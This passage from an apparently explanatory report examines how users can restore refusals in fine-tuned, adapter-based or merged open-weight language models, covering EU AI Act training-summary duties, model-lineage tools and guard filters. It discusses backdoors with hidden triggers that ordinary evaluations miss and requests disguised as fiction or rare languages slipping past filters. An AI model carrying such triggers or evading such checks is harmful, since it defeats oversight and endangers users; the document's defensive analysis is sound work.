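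Many models also lack a named ancestor. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) reports that Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were labelled for text generation. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of the site's models documented no parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models and found that, from one generation to the next, descriptions became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences also tended to become more permissive, which suggests that some people drop conditions they had no right to drop.

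Large companies are in this position too. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither firm has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so neither is likely to have a contractual right to ask for training data.

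A company can also lose data it once had. A contractor may have deleted patient records at the end of a project, or the licence for a collection of text may have run out. Model licences can change too. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and a firm that failed to get one might lose the right to use later versions of the model its own was built from.

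### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to describe their training data but not to release it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on training summaries, anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open-source. The summary lists the large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, and describes private data in more general terms. It could therefore help a user find a publicly available safety dataset, but it wouldn't include the developer's private examples or ratings.

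The duty began on 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before then, including most of the models in the experiments described so far. If a developer can no longer find some of the information for an older model, they must say so in the summary and explain why. Fines became possible on 2 August 2026 and can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

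Regulation 2026/1744, a July 2026 amendment, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also describes. These duties for general-purpose models continued to apply, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The regulation also gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, new powers to request information and impose daily penalties. The Commission can now also restrict a model's access to the market, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

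Enforcement seems to have had an effect. In March 2026 only four providers had published a summary, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). By December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that needed one but apparently had none. The summaries vary widely in quality. The lab gave Apertus, from the Swiss National AI Institute (2026), an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both, and Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F. No Qwen model appears on any of the lab's lists.

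The rules apply to few of the people who modify models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens. Full fine-tuning uses about as much compute per token, so a modifier would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to take on those duties. A typical fine-tune on 10 million tokens uses about a millionth of the original compute. Almost none of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face will therefore need a summary, and any summary that is required has to describe only the data added in the modification.

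An exemption in the Act also makes repair harder. Providers must normally give companies that build on their models documentation about where the training data came from and how they selected it. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to do this unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. People who download such models are the most likely to need the documentation, because they are the ones who can change the weights.

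### An adapter on a known aligned ancestor

Suppose someone downloads a medical question-answering LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model refuses less with the adapter than without it. This is the easiest case to repair because the user has the ancestor (level 2) and can download lists of harmful and harmless requests (level 3) and safety examples (level 5). Level 4 is available only if someone has trained a repair tool for this ancestor.

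Because the adapter is a separate file, the user can switch it off, see which refusals return, and use those as the target for the repair. The user can then shrink the adapter, delete parts of it or train it on a few refusals, and compare the result with the ancestor on as many requests as they like. Refusals of plainly harmful requests should mostly come back.

The comparison still can't show which changes the adapter's maker wanted, and the user can't fully check what the repair damaged. For example, the maker may have trained the adapter on rare diseases, and a user without those training examples may never think to test it on them. Backdoor scanning works best here because the adapter is the update, but WeightWatch still raises an alarm only when someone uses the trigger.

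All of this assumes that the ancestor listed for the adapter or model is correct. Ritch checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face by comparing weights. Two models appeared unrelated to their listed parents, and several others were much closer to a different model. Eight of the latter were labeled as descendants of the chat model Qwen3-1.7B. Their weights differed from it by 9.5% of its size, but differed from the unaligned Qwen3-1.7B-Base by only 0.09%. Ritch does not go as far as calling the labels wrong.

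If the labels are wrong, a repair that relies on them would subtract the chat model and get an "update" about a hundred times as long as the real one, nearly all of it the chat training with its sign reversed. Safe LoRA's exact projector leaves a reversed alignment update unchanged, so it would repair nothing. The user would be trying to restore refusals that these eight models probably never learned.

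### An adapter on a base model that nobody aligned

An adapter made for a base model has no earlier safety to restore, but the developer may have published a chat version of the same base. The user can then attach the adapter to the chat model, which gives the same weights as adding a chat vector. The adapter may weaken the chat model's refusals, but the user can now treat the original refusals as the standard to restore, as in the previous case. The adapter may also work less well on the chat model, since its maker trained it on the base model's activations. The Chinese model that Huang and colleagues built this way suggests that this loss can be small.

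If there is no chat version, level 2 is unavailable unless someone has aligned the base model. A short system prompt may help a good deal, as it did for Pythia 12B. Calibration prompts can yield a refusal direction, but a model that rarely refuses is a poor source for one. At level 4, NeWTral stopped most attacks on such adapters. Training on both safety examples and expert questions (level 5) worked even better, but the user doesn't have the expert questions.

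The user can't check whether the repaired model behaves as it should have, because no earlier version exists to compare it with. The repair succeeds if the model meets a chosen standard. When the repair uses a borrowed chat model or a ready-made tool, someone the user doesn't know has chosen that standard.

### A merged checkpoint of unknown origin

The hardest case is a single file of weights, perhaps a merge of several fine-tunes, with no record of what went into it. Prompts, calibration and new training are still possible, but most ready-made tools won't work, because NeWTral needs an adapter's two separate matrices and *HyperSafe* needs a network fitted to the right ancestor model. Averaging, projection and most safety vectors can't be used until someone finds an ancestor.

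That is now cheaper than it sounds. Ritch's method, Spanner, describes each layer by how it relates tokens that both models know, so it can compare models of different sizes. It then treats the layers of each model as a set of directions and measures the angle between the two sets. The angle is 0 for identical models and close to 1.571, a right angle, for unrelated ones. Removing 4 of a model's 28 layers, for example, should give

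arccos √(24/28) = 0.388,

and the measured value was the same. Fine-tuned models had a median angle of 0.141 from their parents, while independent models had one of 1.568.

Spanner recognised 82 of 83 documented parent-child pairs at a false alarm rate of 1%. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion weights with one another cost about $30, excluding download time. Reordering a model's internal dimensions defeats a simple subtraction of weights but doesn't affect this measure. However, Ritch didn't test it against anyone trying to hide a model's origin, and it doesn't show which of two related models came first.

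Bin Adil and Aamir go further and try to recover the recipe of a merge. Their tool reads a sample of the weights, about 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the 15 gigabytes of a typical 7-billion-weight model. Most merging methods add up the parents' weights in fixed proportions, so the sampled weights y of the merged model should be the same mixture of the parents' samples xᵢ. The parents are nearly identical, which makes the proportions hard to read off directly. The tool therefore requires them to add up to 1 and subtracts a shared base x₀ from everything:

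y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀).

Suppose the base is (10, 10), a medical model is (11, 10), a coding model is (10, 12) and the merge is (10.6, 10.8). Subtracting the base leaves (1, 0) for the medical model, (0, 2) for the coding model and (0.6, 0.8) for the merge. The merge is therefore 60% medical and 40% coding. On a real merge with a published recipe, the tool came within 0.011 of the true proportions.

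Bin Adil and Aamir built the tool to settle disputes about who copied whom, but a recipe would also be useful for repair. If one parent refuses very little, the user could redo the merge after repairing that parent or giving it a smaller share. This works only if the parents are public and on the list of candidates. Further training also makes the recipe harder to recover. On a scale where an exact merge scores about 1, a merge later fine-tuned scores about 0.4, and an ordinary fine-tune that isn't a merge scores about 0.25.

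Neither tool can detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers. Spanner missed only one pair, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. Meta had made the smaller model by cutting down the larger one and then distilling it, and the angle between them was 1.565, nearly the same as between two unrelated models.

If the search fails, the user can still make the model refuse obviously harmful requests, but can't find out what it used to refuse, what its makers added on purpose or whether it contains a backdoor. WeightWatch is unreliable without an earlier checkpoint to subtract.

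### When the missing data matters

Access to the original safety data makes surprisingly little difference to whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, its original safety data preserved its safety no better than examples the model had written itself, although OLMo-2 was very safe to begin with.

New examples are also cheap to produce, and a few hundred can restore most of the safety. Many of the models people use are small enough to train with very little computing power. Longpre and colleagues found that the median model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had 406 million weights. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model for a few thousand dollars. The same access lets the model's owner restore refusals, probably for no more than that.

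This argument is convincing only for behaviour that everyone agrees on and anyone can test. The mean downloaded model had 20.8 billion weights, about 50 times the median, because a minority of users run very large models. Some of these have a trillion weights, and few of their users could retrain them. Training may not be most of the work. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months. Much of that time would presumably go into testing and adjusting the rest of the system, and a substantial repair would require some of the same work.

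Public safety examples don't contain a bank's lending rules or a hospital's policy on fatal doses, so someone has to write those cases. Users who have lost the fine-tuning data also have no good way to check that the repaired model can still do its job. The serious loss for these users is the specialised data, not the developer's original safety examples.

The problem is worst where users have reason to distrust the model. Teaching it to refuse a list of harmful requests does not show what it will do when a backdoor trigger appears. The House chairmen argue that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. They have a reason to stress the danger, since they are campaigning for an American alternative, but the backdoor experiments support this claim. The same concern applies equally to a model from an anonymous user in any other country.

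One proposed remedy, reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), is an AI bill of materials. If it listed every model inside a product and the models those came from, it would probably help repair more than Europe's training summaries do. Users can do little with a summary's list of scraped websites, but if they know which model theirs came from, they can download it as a working example of the policy they want to restore.

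### Filters around the model

A user who can't repair a model, or can't tell whether a repair worked, can filter its inputs, its outputs or both. A guard model such as Llama Guard reads them and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It needs neither the filtered model's training data nor an ancestor, so it works as well on a merge of unknown origin as on any other model. It can also protect a model whose weights the user can't change.

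The filter results described earlier vary widely. Llama Guard stopped nearly all malicious requests to a cybersecurity model, while the newer Llama Guard 4 apparently missed more than half of the harmful requests in the *HyperSafe* tests. These results depend largely on what each developer counts as harmful, so a user should test a filter on their own requests before relying on it.

Adding a filter to a repaired model can make it safer, but perhaps by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose the repaired model answers 10% of harmful requests and the filter misses half of all harmful answers. If the two fail independently, 5% of harmful requests get through. But requests disguised as fiction or written in a rare language may get past both, and the figure could then stay close to 10%. Using both can also block more harmless requests. If each wrongly blocks a different 2%,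 together they block 4%.

A filter also needs supervision. Its developer trained it on labelled examples of harm, which puts it at access level 4, and those labels determine what it blocks. The hospital and the school from the previous section would still disagree about whether to block information on fatal doses, so one of them would have to adjust or replace the filter.

A filter on a model's answers has an advantage over most repairs for backdoors, because it can work without anyone knowing the trigger. Instructions for making a weapon look the same whatever prompted them. The filter would be much less useful against a backdoor that inserts a subtle weakness into code, because the code would look ordinary.

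Running a model with a filter takes more compute than running a repaired model alone. Llama Guard 4 is larger than many of the models it would protect, although *HyperSafe*'s classifier is far smaller than its main model. A filter also protects only the people who use the model through it. That is enough for a company like Airbnb, whose customers never receive the weights. Someone who publishes a model for others to download can't make them run the filter, so the refusals have to be in the weights.
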